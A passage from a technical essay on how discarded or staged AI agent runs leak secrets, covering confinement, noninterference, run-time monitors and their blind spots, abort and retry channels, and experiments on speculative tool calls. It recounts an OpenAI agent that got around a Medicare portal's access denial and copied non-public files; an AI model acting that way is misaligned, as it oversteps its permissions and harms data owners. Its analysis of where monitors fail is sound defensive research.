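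### Rotating keys, deleting logs and wiping the context

A developer who discovers a disclosure can still reduce the harm. For example, she can rotate the API key by getting a new one from the payment provider and cancelling the old one, which makes the old key useless to anyone who holds it. Rotation is a very good remedy for exposed passwords and keys, and she should use it whenever a discarded run may have exposed one.

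But she has to know the agent read the key, and the diff does not show this. Anyone who obtained the key may also have used it before she cancelled it. Rotation also works only for information she can replace. The shop can get a new API key, but the customer cannot reasonably get a new name, and an unannounced product stays known to whoever saw its package name.

The search company could also delete its log entry. A contract or data-protection law may require this, and deletion protects the customer if someone later breaks into the company's systems. The proposition on erasure still holds, because it concerns what the runtime can do and what the observer has already seen. Here the observer deletes the entry from its own machines at someone else's request.

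The developer usually cannot check that the company has found every copy, including those in backups and in reports derived from the log. She may also have no contract with some observers, such as a network operator between her office and the registry. An agreement that the provider will not store queries is more reliable than a later request for deletion, but it has to be in place before the agent sends its first query.

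Wiping the agent's context means deleting the text that the harness sends to the model with each request. The staging system can and should do this itself, because it stops the agent from putting the key into a later request. Wiping the context is a complete remedy if the run used a model on the developer's own machine, made no external reads and left no copy in a log or in the agent's notes. In the payment-test run, however, a hosted model would already have received the key, and deleting the local conversation does not delete the provider's copy.

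### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened files it had no permission to read on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had assigned the agent to research public spending on medicines. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the task was part of an internal evaluation, and the agent got around the restrictions after the website denied it some of the information. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent copied non-public health statistics and internal files.

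The direct harm seems to have been limited. Australian officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patient records (BOL News, *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records (Reuters, in The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). But the government lost control over who had its unpublished files, and it had to open a forensic investigation to find out what else the agent might have reached.

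TechRadar reports that the agent apparently also wrote files to an internal server. Even if OpenAI had undone all of those writes, it would still have received the statistics.

The trace model only partly covers this case. Mohammadi and colleagues measure what outsiders learn about the person or organisation that an agent works for. On the Medicare portal, information instead flowed from an outsider's files into the run, and OpenAI, the company operating the agent, gained it. Even if Δᵢ had been empty for every outside observer, that would not have protected the Australian government.

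The case also shows how late a clean-up can start. The agent entered the portal on 18 June. OpenAI says it learned of this only in August, and TechRadar reports that it did so on 11 August, during a review of model activity. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the event. By OpenAI's account, nobody could have begun to assess the damage or delete the copies for almost eight weeks.

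Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. Infobae reports that he credited this monitoring with a faster warning in another case, when OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about improper access within 48 hours. In November, the Australian government accepted a review's recommendation to make such reports mandatory. An owner who hears within two days can ask for deletion and change exposed passwords much sooner, but the company that ran the agent will already have read the files.

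## What it means for a discarded run to leak nothing

Computer scientists were trying to stop programs from passing on what they read long before anyone staged an agent's changes. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program and needs its answer, but wants nobody else to learn what the program has seen. Lampson called this the confinement problem and pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence. Similarly, the diff from the payment-test run shows the poor fix but not the search.

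Lampson lists ways a program can leak data to its owner. In the simple cases, the program remembers the data until the owner next uses the program, writes the data to a file the owner can open, or sends the owner a message. It can also encode the data in the bill for its services, or signal through file locks and the load on the machine. Staging holds back files and messages, but an agent that keeps notes between runs can still remember the data.

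The strictest remedy is total isolation, where the program calls no other program. Lampson thought this impractical and proposed a weaker rule, under which the confined program may call only programs that are either trusted or confined as well. A developer cannot confine a search company, so under this rule her agent may search only if she trusts the company with whatever the query might contain. Lampson also proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything that goes into the remaining channels. In the payment-test run, the developer would write the search query herself and choose the packages in advance.

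### The same run with two different keys

Lampson's rules describe how to build confinement. Testing whether a system achieves it requires a definition of leaking nothing. The standard definition is noninterference, which goes back to *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982). According to SRI, the research institute where the theory was developed, one party does not interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees.

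For a staged run, this means changing the secret, keeping everything else the same and comparing what the observer sees. Let *S*(*p*, *k*) be the issued trace of a run with public inputs *p* and secret *k*. As before, *O*ᵢ is the view of observer *i*. The system satisfies noninterference towards that observer if, for all public inputs and every pair of secrets *k* and *k*′:

*O*ᵢ(*S*(*p*, *k*)) = *O*ᵢ(*S*(*p*, *k*′))

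In the payment-test run, *k* is the API key. The public inputs are the task, the rest of the project and the answers that outside servers would give to any request. Suppose the settings file holds either a live key, which moves real money, or a test key, and the two kinds begin with different letters.

| What the agent does with the key | Search with a live key | Search with a test key | What the search company learns about the key |
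|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | The error message | The error message | Nothing |
| Notices the first letters | Help with declined cards | Help with test-mode payments | Which kind of key it is |
| Pastes it into the query | The error message and the live key | The error message and the test key | The whole key |

Only the agent that ignores the key satisfies noninterference. A scanner that searched outgoing traffic for the key would catch the agent that pastes it but miss the agent that notices the first letters, because neither of that agent's queries contains any part of the key.

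The result also depends on the secret and the observer. Even the agent that ignores the key sends the customer's name, so its query would change if the test data held a different name. It satisfies noninterference for the key but not for the name. If it uses a hosted model, it also fails for the key towards the model provider, which receives the settings file. (Δᵢ measures something else, since it compares the issued calls of one run with the committed ones.)

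A language model chooses its words partly at random, so two runs could differ even with the same key. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares probability distributions. Its condition is that switching from one secret to another changes the distribution of outgoing events by at most a small amount δ, whatever else the agent reads. The comparison uses the raw bytes of each event, so it also covers a secret that the agent has encoded, paraphrased or split across several requests. Li and colleagues use the condition as a standard and do not claim that their own system meets it.

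### Why one recorded trace cannot settle the question

Suppose the developer's complete log of one run shows that the agent read a live key and then searched for help with declined cards. To judge whether the search leaked anything, she would have to know what the agent would have searched for if it had read a test key instead, and the log does not contain that.

No rule that judges traces one at a time can correctly separate agents that leak from agents that don't. Agent A always searches for help with declined cards, and agent B always searches for help with test-mode payments, whichever key they find. Both satisfy noninterference, so a correct rule has to accept all their traces. Agent C searches for declined cards when it finds a live key and for test-mode payments when it finds a test key. Each of C's traces is also a possible trace of A or B, so the rule has to accept C as well, even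 though C's search reveals which kind of key it found.

Noninterference is therefore a property of a set of traces. Clarkson and Schneider coined the term "hyperproperty" for such requirements in 2008. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) covers this history and surveys methods for specifying and checking hyperproperties.

Reviewing a tool before anyone uses it poses a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues describe a mail tool whose code sends whatever text the model writes. The tool's instructions may be to fill in a fixed template or to copy a password into the message. The code is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who judges by the code alone cannot safely remove the run-time checks from either version.

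A developer can still gather evidence by running the agent many times with each of two dummy keys and comparing the outgoing traffic. This takes little effort and should expose crude leaks. But some differences will be due to chance, and matching samples do not rule out a leak that only an unusual web page would trigger.

### A rule for a single trace

Although no rule for single traces is equivalent to noninterference, a stricter rule can guarantee it under certain conditions. One candidate, in temporal logic, is:

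G(readSecret → (¬externalRequest W commit))

- readSecret is true at a step where the run reads something with a secret label.
- externalRequest is true at a step where a request leaves for an outside party.
- commit is true at the step where the run's changes take effect.
- G means "at every step of the trace".
- The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true", and ¬ means "not".
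- W is "weak until". What stands to its left must hold until what stands to its right becomes true, or for the rest of the trace if that never happens.

After a run reads a secret, it may not make any external request before it commits. If it aborts instead, it may not make any after the read. The ordinary "until" operator of temporal logic can't express this rule because it requires the commit to happen, so a run that read a secret and was then discarded would break the rule even if it made no external requests.

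Two runs with the same public inputs and random choices but different keys send identical requests until the agent first reads the key, because nothing depends on the key before then. After that read, neither run sends anything before commit. If the developer discards both runs, every outside party has received the same requests in both cases. The rule can therefore guarantee noninterference, but only if every secret has a label, the trace contains every request, and observers learn nothing from timing or from the outcome of the run.

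Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) arrive at nearly the same rule in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. They say that enforcing noninterference in their agent would essentially mean forbidding any call that may write public data after any call that may read secret data. They consider this too restrictive, and the payment-test run suggests why. If the agent opens the settings file and then downloads a package that the developer named in her instructions, the request is the same whatever the key is, but the rule still forbids it. If requests to a hosted model count as external, the agent cannot take another step after opening the file.

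The rule can also miss a leak. Suppose only the settings file is labelled secret, and the agent runs the test first. It then searches for the error message, which includes the customer's name, and opens the settings file afterwards. No external request follows the labelled read, so the trace satisfies the rule. Labelling the test output as secret would catch this leak, but it would also block the search.

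### What a run-time monitor can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider described which policies a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it. The monitor has access to only one run, up to the present step, so it can enforce only safety properties. When a run violates a safety property, it does so at a definite step, and no later step can undo the violation.

The temporal rule is a safety property. A run breaks it by making a particular request, and a monitor can block that request if it records whether the run has already read a secret. Noninterference is not a safety property, because no single step of agent C's run is wrong in itself. A monitor can enforce noninterference only by applying a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless runs.

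*APPA* (2026) describes conditions of this kind for agents. One type requires that a certain effect has not occurred earlier in the run. If it has, nothing the agent does later can satisfy the condition, and the call can go ahead only if an authority that the operator registered in advance grants a waiver for that call. The waiver makes the strict rule more usable, since the developer could approve the one download she had asked for, but it also makes her responsible for judging whether the request depends on the key.

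Costa and colleagues describe an agent that attaches labels to data as it moves through the run. They show that this monitoring can enforce safety properties and explicit secrecy, a weaker form of confidentiality. Explicit secrecy rules out direct flows of secret data to public places, but an observer who sees which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something about the secret.

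### Requests that the trace does not contain

A monitor can check only the events it receives. If the harness records only tool calls, running the payment test counts as one event, even if the test program contacts several servers. Those requests don't appear in any tool call, so externalRequest stays false and the monitor reports that the run followed the rule.

Chen and colleagues state the problem in general terms. Each mechanism *M* sees only a projection π of the full history *H*, and it cannot distinguish two histories with the same projection:

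*H* ≡ₘ *H*′ ⟺ πₘ(*H*) = πₘ(*H*′)

If only one of the two histories breaks the policy, *M* cannot reliably block it and allow the other. For example, a build that downloads its libraries can look the same to the harness as one that finds them in a local cache.

The developer could fix this gap by recording requests where traffic leaves the sandbox as well as at the tool call. Her log would then include the requests the test program made. She still could not tell from a single log, even a complete one, whether a request depended on the key.

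### What the commit decision reveals

Even if a discarded run sends nothing that depends on the key, an outsider may see that somebody discarded it. The fix will be missing from the shop's code repository, which may be public, and any message the run left in the outbox will never arrive. Suppose an automatic check approves runs only if the settings file holds a test key. Anyone who expected the fix and sees that it is missing can suspect that the file holds a live key.

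A choice between two outcomes conveys at most one bit. If the check approves a run with probability *q*, and the key alone determines the result, an observer learns on average:

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*) bits

This equals one bit when both outcomes are equally likely and about 0.47 bits when the check approves 90% of runs. Over *n* runs, the total can reach *n* bits.

*Safe Serializable Secure Scheduling* (Sheff, Magrino and colleagues, 2016) describes a related leak in databases, called an abort channel, using a hospital as an example. A trusted employee runs a program that checks each patient's HIV status and reads the patient's address only if the result is positive. At the same time, a second employee, who is allowed to see addresses but not diagnoses, updates every address. Her update to an address can conflict with the program only if the program reads that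 address, so if an update aborts, she learns that the patient has HIV.

Sheff and colleagues tried this on a working system, with a simulated network delay and carefully tuned timing. The second employee received an abort roughly every 20 seconds. Defences against timing leaks do not stop this leak because the abort is an explicit message. To close the channel, they had the program read every patient's address, whatever the diagnosis, and used a new commit protocol. After that, aborts were equally likely whether or not the patient had HIV. They also proved that no protocol can guarantee both security and progress for every set of transactions.

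The corresponding solution for staging is to base the decision to discard a run on facts that do not depend on the secret. The check could reject every run that opened the settings file, whichever kind of key it found there, but this would also reject good fixes. Version checks that guard against stale data need similar care, because when a run aborts due to a changed record, its owner learns that somebody changed it.

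Automatic retries make a one-bit leak much more serious. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) finds that CaMeL, an agent system that tracks labels, runs its retry loop outside the part that does the tracking. Each attempt can reveal whether the policy blocked it, so repeated untracked attempts could disclose an entire secret bit by bit. A limit on retries would bound the loss. Uninformative refusals also help. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) chooses each refusal from a fixed set of templates that contain no protected data.

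### Why useful agents need declassification

The API key exists so that the shop's software can send it to the payment provider. With a different key, the provider would receive a different request, so every successful login violates strict noninterference towards the provider. A search for help with an error also has to depend on the error. An agent that met strict noninterference for all its private inputs and all observers could send only requests it would have sent without those inputs.

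Useful agents therefore need declassification, a deliberate and authorised release of part of a secret. The definition can accommodate this. Let *D*ᵢ(*k*) be what the policy allows observer *i* to learn about *k*. The condition then applies only to pairs of secrets for which the permitted part is the same:

*D*ᵢ(*k*) = *D*ᵢ(*k*′) ⇒ *O*ᵢ(*S*(*p*, *k*)) = *O*ᵢ(*S*(*p*, *k*′))

For the payment provider, *D*ᵢ returns the whole key. For the search company, *D*ᵢ could return nothing about the key, and the error message without the customer's name. The usefulness of the amended condition depends on the choice of *D*ᵢ, because a policy that permitted everything would satisfy it trivially.

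In Ma and Schmid's system, a trusted gateway stores protected data and gives the agent a reference number in place of the raw value. Their proof that the raw data stays out of the agent's runtime covers only this basic design. In the version they tested, the gateway also provides a short summary, because the agent often needs to know something about the data to plan. The summary keeps up to eight fields and up to 512 characters of each text field, with identifiers such as email addresses replaced. A separate theorem bounds how much the summaries help an adversary distinguish protected values. An error message shorter than 512 characters could pass through largely intact, so the developer would still have to check whether the gateway recognises a customer's name as an identifier.

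Without such exceptions, an agent may be unable to complete many of its tasks. Garby and colleagues cite results for *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which enforces information-flow policies on code that an agent writes. The agent completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without the policies and 8 with them. The developers observed that many of the tasks required flows that no secure policy would allow.

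### What researchers have proved about agents

Several recent papers prove guarantees of this kind for language-model agents. The guarantees differ in strength, and each depends on conditions the operator must provide.

| Work | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues | Explicit secrecy | The model is deterministic; adversaries cannot see model queries; timing and packet sizes do not count |
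| Garby and colleagues | Probabilistic noninterference, except for whether a run finishes | Labels are correct at the source; sensitive tools check them; all data sources are inside the program |
| Ma and Schmid | Raw protected data stays out of the agent's runtime if there are no summaries | Every sensitive read goes through the gateway; the gateway classifies fields correctly; the trusted components are sound |
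| Mohammadi and colleagues | No forbidden field enters Δᵢ | Every request, log and cache is behind the monitor; labels are correct; rewritten requests really drop the forbidden content |
| Li and colleagues | No recorded path leads from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe action | The record captures the real flows and effects; blocking a path in the record blocks it in reality |

Garby and colleagues' result is the closest to noninterference as defined above. They designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, including text from the model and code that the model writes. Their theorem covers every program in the language, and a proof assistant checked it. Like most such theorems, it lets a secret influence whether a run finishes, and a run that the policy stops counts as unfinished. If *u* and *u*′ are the probabilities that the run fails to finish with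 two different secrets, they show that the distributions of visible results differ by at most (*u* + *u*′)/2, where 1 would mean no overlap. If the policy stopped 10% of runs with one secret and 30% with another, the bound would be 0.2.

For a discarded run, the assumption about data sources is a serious limitation. The theorem compares the final states of runs, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge they do not yet model general interaction with outside tools. The tools in their banking tests were functions inside the program. Applying the theorem to the payment-test run would require modeling each search and download as an output that the observer keeps even when the developer discards the rest.

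Mohammadi and colleagues' theorem directly addresses outgoing requests, and they state that each of its assumptions is necessary. An agent with an ordinary shell violates the first assumption, because a test program can contact a server without going through the monitor. Li and colleagues prove their guarantee for a strict version of their system, but all their experiments use a looser version that can restore blocked calls, so the low attack rates they report were not measured on the version the proof covers.

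The proofs also rest on different assumptions about the model provider. Costa and colleagues assume that adversaries cannot see what the agent sends to the model, so their guarantee does not cover a provider that receives the settings file. Mohammadi and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case either. Ma and Schmid distrust the whole runtime that drives the model. In their design, a hosted model would receive a reference number and perhaps a summary, and the key would stay in the trusted store.

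## Speculative lookups: what they reveal and which controls reduce it

An agent spends much of its time waiting, because each tool call has to return before the model can choose the next one. Some runtimes shorten the wait by predicting which calls the agent will need and issuing them early. A wrong prediction does little harm on the user's own machine, since the runtime discards the result, but if the call went to an outside service, that service may keep a record of it. Mohammadi and colleagues tested how much an observer can learn from such calls and which controls help. Many of their findings also apply to an agent's ordinary lookups, like the web search in the payment-test run.

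### Why runtimes issue calls early

Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *Speculative Interaction Agents* that a conversation with a voice assistant feels natural only if the assistant replies within about a second, but reasoning and tool calls can add several seconds. Their system passes the user's words to the model in small groups as she speaks, and the model may call tools before she finishes the sentence. If her later words make a call pointless, the system discards the result.

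The developers sort the tools by hand. Those that only read count as safe and run at once, while those that change something wait for a commit point, when the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its pending calls. In tests on a set of laptop-assistant tasks, using a real-time model from OpenAI and simulated speech, this cut the delay from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds, while accuracy fell slightly, from 54.9% to 53.2%. But if the user says "find me a clinic, no, a pharmacy", the search for clinics may already have gone out.

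*Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) speeds up agents by having a faster model predict the result of a slow step. The runtime then launches the call that would follow, without waiting for the real result. In a multi-stage search, the fast model predicts what Wikipedia will return and uses that to send the next query. In a shop dialogue, it predicts that a customer wants to return an item and, before she asks, checks whether she can.

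Ye and colleagues also work out how much time this can save. Let *p* be the chance that one guess leads to the right next call, and *k* the number of independent guesses the runtime makes at once. The chance that at least one is right is:

*p*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If guessing takes no time, the share of time saved over a long run approaches *p*(*k*)/(1 + *p*(*k*)), where *p*(*k*) is the chance that at least one of *k* guesses is right. Even perfect guessing therefore saves only half the time. With *p* = 0.3 for each guess, one guess saves at most 23% and three guesses at most 40%. But if the three guesses lead to different calls, at least two are useless, and an outside service may receive all three. In their tests, Ye and colleagues predicted up to 55% of next actions correctly and cut delays by up to 20%.

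Their method assumes that abandoned calls have no externally visible side effects, or that the runtime can roll them back. They consider this true in practice for web searches and email lookups, as long as traffic is modest, but this ignores what the search company learns. *AOSpec* (2026), a newer system, runs early calls in sandboxes that can revert changes to files and processes, and it excludes effects it cannot isolate. Such a rule would exclude a web search only if the designer counts disclosure as an effect.

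### The test with a hidden topic

In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, each task has a hidden sensitive topic, such as a health, legal or employment problem. A language model acts as the adversary. It receives a list of all the topics in the task set, along with what an outside provider could record about the run, and tries to pick the hidden topic. "Recovery" is the share of runs in which it picks correctly. The main adversary was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

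The agent had tools for searching the web, documents, a calendar, customer records and email. Most experiments used simulated tools. When a language model did the planning, it proposed a median of eight early calls per task, and the agent abandoned more than 80% of those calls.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared twelve policies on three main task sets, running each task three times:

- 30 tasks with fixed plans, where the calls that the agent needs are the same under every policy.
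- The same 30 tasks with a language model as planner.
- 150 tasks in which they recorded one set of early calls per task and repetition and replayed it through every policy, which gives 450 paired trials per policy.

Random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time with 30 topics and 0.7% with 150, so the columns below are not comparable with one another. A dash marks an untested combination.

| Policy | What it does with early calls | Fixed plans | Real planner | Paired replay |
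|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Sends them all | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| No speculation | Issues none, only the calls the agent needs | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Read-only restriction | Sends only calls to read-only tools | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Allowlist | Sends only calls to permitted tools | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Late scrubbing | Cleans the trace after the agent has chosen | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
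| Early scrubbing | Removes personal details from free text before sending | – | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Rewriting | Replaces sensitive arguments with generic ones | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Local substitute | Answers from a trusted internal source | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Confidence gate | Holds back calls the agent probably won't need | – | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Taint matching | Blocks calls containing text from listed sensitive sources | – | 0.33 | 0.08 |
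| Field-level taint | Does the same for individual fields | – | – | 0.07 |
| Refusal | Drops any call with a sensitive label | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.08 |

The fixed plans give the clearest evidence that early calls leak. The necessary calls never change in these plans, so the rise from 0.44 to 0.97 must come from the additional ones. With a real planner the difference is smaller, 0.34 against 0.49, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.24 to 0.44 and 0.39 to 0.59), so we can't be certain how much speculation adds in realistic use. The evidence that the agent's necessary calls leak on their own is much stronger, since 0.34 is about ten times the rate of random guessing.

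With a real planner, rewriting and the local substitute reduced leakage much more than switching speculation off. They can do this because they also affect calls that the agent ends up using. If the agent uses a call that the prototype answered locally, it keeps the local answer and never contacts the provider. In a separate run of the 150 tasks, the substitute policy sent the provider no calls, so a recovery of zero is unsurprising. With fixed plans, the necessary call still went out, and the substitute did about as well as switching speculation off.

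### Why filters and permissions did not help

In the paired replay, late scrubbing and the allowlist left average recovery unchanged, and early scrubbing made no significant difference. Recovery was slightly higher with the read-only restriction than with no control (0.124 against 0.104, *p* = 0.035). Mohammadi and colleagues explain that the restriction lets through the searches and lookups that carry the most information. Eleven policies were compared against the same baseline, so the difference could also be due to chance. Rewriting and the local substitute both reduced recovery (*p* < 0.0001 for each).

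Late scrubbing fails because the provider already has the query. Early scrubbing acts in time, but it looks for patterns such as personal identifiers in free text, and the topic of a request is often in structured fields or in the address of a document collection. In a small trial with nine tasks, the adversary found the topic in all nine from tool names and arguments, in five from tool names and destinations, and in three from tool names alone. Hiding the topic in the destination addresses did not help, because the adversary could still find it from the arguments.

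A stronger adversary would probably do better. Opus averaged 0.33 across all twelve policies on the 30 tasks, while a simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples from the same tasks reached 0.65. A search company with years of query logs may perform more like the trained classifier than like a model that sees one trace.

The tasks in all three sets are artificial and mostly sensitive, so the absolute figures do not estimate how often real agents reveal a secret. Mohammadi and colleagues also tried 66 tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Shavit used. On the 20 privacy-related tasks, recovery was 0.75 with no control or with the read-only restriction, 0.85 with early scrubbing, and zero with rewriting or a substitute. They had started with 86 tasks but excluded 20 that some policies could not complete. This exclusion may have favoured the policies that break tasks.

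### Real search engines, delay and answer quality

On nine tasks with the Brave search engine, recovery was 0.67 with no control and 0.44 with rewriting, a difference of two tasks. A larger trial sent queries from all 30 tasks to DuckDuckGo, three times each, and recovery fell from 0.49 to 0.04 with rewriting. Both figures and their confidence intervals are identical to those from the simulated tools. The DuckDuckGo trial is therefore useful mainly as a check that the rewritten text is what leaves the machine, and less as an independent measurement.

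The time savings were modest. With one search tool, speculation reduced the median task time by only 5.4%, from 8.39 to 7.94 seconds, because the planning model caused most of the delay. The 99th-percentile task time rose from 11.6 to 14.2 seconds. On tasks with at least three parallel lookups, the median saving was 12.3%, compared with 11.3% when rewriting was used and 9.6% with the local substitute.

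To measure answer quality, another model scored the final answers to 30 tasks. Average scores for the twelve policies ranged from 0.77 to 0.83. The policy of not speculating scored highest, while rewriting and the substitute both scored 0.79. All the confidence intervals overlapped, and each was about ten percentage points wide, so this test could miss a drop of several points in answer quality.

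Switching speculation off is a reasonable default for sensitive work. Doing so gives up a saving of roughly 5% to 12% but eliminates abandoned calls. Necessary calls still disclose information, and controlling that requires deciding on each request before sending it.

### Five possible decisions about a request

Mohammadi and colleagues place a monitor between the planner and everything outside. For each request, the monitor reads a contract, a set of rules written in advance, and takes one of five actions:

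- **Allow:** it sends the request unchanged.
- **Rewrite:** it replaces sensitive arguments, for instance by removing a name or widening a date range, and sends the result.
- **Substitute:** it answers from a trusted local source and sends nothing.
- **Defer:** it holds an early request until the agent decides to use that branch, then decides again. If the agent abandons the branch, the request never leaves.
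- **Block:** it refuses the request.

The monitor applies the rules in a fixed order. It first blocks tools and destinations that the contract does not permit, then defers early calls that the planner rates as unlikely to be needed. Next, it rewrites requests with highly sensitive arguments, then checks whether the contract requires a local substitute. It can also defer requests because of a limit on the number of sensitive requests per task. If a label is missing, the monitor defers or blocks the request.

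The monitor checks for sensitive arguments before it checks whether the contract requires a local substitute, so a request that meets both conditions still leaves in rewritten form. An operator who wants such requests to stay inside would have to swap the two rules.

Mohammadi and colleagues' guarantee that no forbidden field enters Δᵢ holds whether the agent later uses a call or abandons it, but it does not cover a hosted model's provider. Each of its three assumptions can fail in an ordinary setup:

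1. **Complete mediation.** Every request has to reach the monitor first, so a logging tool that records each query as the agent writes it would break this assumption.
2. **Correct labels.** If a customer's name carries the label "public", the monitor will let it through.
3. **Actions that work.** A rewritten request might still contain the forbidden information, or a local substitute might send it out by another route.

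The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the theorem is most useful as a list of things to check. The second assumption fails in the prototype. Mohammadi and colleagues compared the prototype's labels with those of Claude Opus 4.7 on 394 events, using macro-F1, which averages accuracy over all the classes and equals 1 for perfect labels. The labeller scored 0.10 for the sensitivity of arguments, 0.59 for destinations and 0.45 for effects.

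The score for arguments is low because the labeller never reads them and gives them all the strictest label. Labelling too strictly is the safer mistake for privacy, and it may help explain why rewriting did well. The experiments support rewriting requests broadly, but they don't show that a monitor can pick out the few that need it. When the researchers changed 20% of the sensitive labels to "public" in the paired replay, recovery rose to 0.06 with rewriting and 0.08 with a substitute, compared with 0.12 with no control.

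### Calls that the agent needed

Ordinary tool use leaks information even when no calls are abandoned. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026), Duan, Liu and colleagues had an agent carry out four tasks for each of 1,000 synthetic users, with real tools from 25 servers. Four language models then tried to infer 17 attributes of each user from the tool-call records. They were right 26.25% of the time, compared with 17.97% when they guessed without the records. Linking the records from a user's four tasks raised accuracy to 32.77%. The models guessed exact identifiers correctly only 35 times out of 16,000.

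The increase is moderate, and the 26.25% assumes an observer who sees all the calls in a task, such as a company that routes them. A single service sees only its own calls. But this happened without anyone attacking the agent or planting anything. The arguments and the returned results were the most informative parts of the records, which fits Mohammadi and colleagues' finding about arguments.

*ArguShield* (Fu and Fu, 2026) addresses necessary calls. Its monitor treats each tool call as a draft and decides whether to keep each value, hide it or ask the user. The decision depends on where the value came from, whether the task needs it, and whether the recipient should have it. For example, a phone number may be fine to send to a delivery service but unnecessary for a hotel search.

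On 60 everyday tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare, the monitor reduced the rate at which four models released values without authorisation from 0.84 to 0.09. The agents still completed 97% of the tasks when a simulated user approved every question, and 93% when she refused them all. A privacy instruction in the prompt reduced disclosure at least as much, but the models then completed only 55% to 87% of the tasks. The monitor's main drawback is that it interrupts users. About a fifth of the values triggered a question, and real users may start approving these questions without reading them.

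### Answering a lookup without a live request

A local substitute needs stored data to answer from, and for web searches the closest commercial equivalent is a saved copy of the web. OpenAI's *Web search*, the documentation for its Responses API, describes a setting that limits the search tool to cached and indexed pages, though live access is the default. Older preview versions of the tool ignore the setting and search live, so a developer with old code may think her agent is offline when it isn't. A separate OpenAI page, also titled *Web search*, lists live, cached and disabled modes for the company's Agents API, again with live as the default.

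OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has had safer defaults. In its March 2026 documentation, OpenAI describes it as searching a cache unless the user changes the setting. But "cached" and similar terms need careful reading. According to *Indexed Web Search* (2026), the "indexed" mode that Codex gained in June 2026 sends live search queries and restricts only which pages the agent can open. That reduces the risk of prompt injection, but a customer's name in the query would still be sent.

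Even a fully cached search is an external read, because OpenAI receives the query. The search adds no new observer if the agent's model also runs at OpenAI, since the company already has the error message, but it does add one if the model runs on the developer's own machine. A live search can involve more parties. Microsoft, for example, warns customers that data sent to its Bing search tools leaves their compliance and geographic boundary.

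OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* warns that saved pages may be missing, incomplete or out of date, and that OpenAI does not guarantee when it will refresh a particular address. Results may not state when OpenAI saved the page, so users may be unable to tell how old an answer is. A page's age matters little for a long-standing error message, but there may be no saved page about a fault that appeared with yesterday's release. Saved pages can also contain malicious instructions.

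Other lookups need different substitutes:

- **Package mirrors.** Many mirrors are not filled beforehand. They fetch a package from the public registry only when somebody first asks for it, so that first request still reveals the name and version, though it comes from the mirror's address. New releases, including security fixes, are unavailable until the mirror updates.
- **Recorded responses.** A developer can save an outside service's reply once and replay it in later runs. The recording cannot answer a new question, and it becomes wrong when the service changes, so a fix may pass the test and fail in production. If the tool makes a live call whenever it finds no recording, the requests that leave are precisely the new ones.
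- **Synthetic data.** Invented customers and orders let the agent run realistic tests without real names. The risk is that they lack the oddity that caused the fault, such as an apostrophe in a surname that breaks the payment form.

OpenAI advises developers whose research uses private records to put the public search and the private lookups in separate requests. The public search then has no access to the records, so it cannot use details from them that would help it find the right page.

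### The customer's name under each action

In the payment-test run, the agent pastes an error message with a customer's name into a web search. The five actions would have these effects:

| Action | What happens | What the search company receives | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The query goes out unchanged | The error message and the name | None |
| Rewrite | The monitor replaces the name with a placeholder | The rest of the error message | Usually small |
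| Substitute | Saved documentation on the developer's machine provides an answer | Nothing | The answer may be old or missing |
| Defer | The query waits until the agent commits to using it | Nothing, or whatever the second decision permits | Delay |
| Block | The monitor refuses the search | Nothing | The agent has to work from the code alone |

Deferring helps with searches that the agent might not need. This agent does need its search, so the query would soon require a second decision and would still contain the name.

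Rewriting is the best choice here. The name is irrelevant to most payment faults, and the rest of the message makes the search useful, so the monitor should remove the name and keep the exact error text. Mohammadi and colleagues tested much broader rewriting, which turned sensitive arguments into generic phrases. That approach would hide more about the shop's difficulties but would probably return general advice on payments.

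The monitor has to find the name first. Fu and Fu's system compares each value with the user's request and with earlier tool results, so it could tell that a name came from the test output rather than the developer's instructions. But it makes one decision per value, and a search query is a single value, so the monitor has to keep or remove the entire query unless it can separate the name from the error text. The shop could instead compare outgoing text with the names in its order database, which would catch an exact copy but miss a misspelling or a nickname.

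The contract's limit also has to be strict enough. Mohammadi and colleagues rank arguments, from lowest to highest, as public, personal, sensitive or intent-revealing, and a customer's name would most naturally count as personal. In their sample contract for web search, they set the limit at "personal" and explain that this blocks the two higher levels, so the name would get through. But their general definition forbids arguments at or above the limit, which would block the name. A developer who adopts the design should test it with an invented name before relying on either reading.

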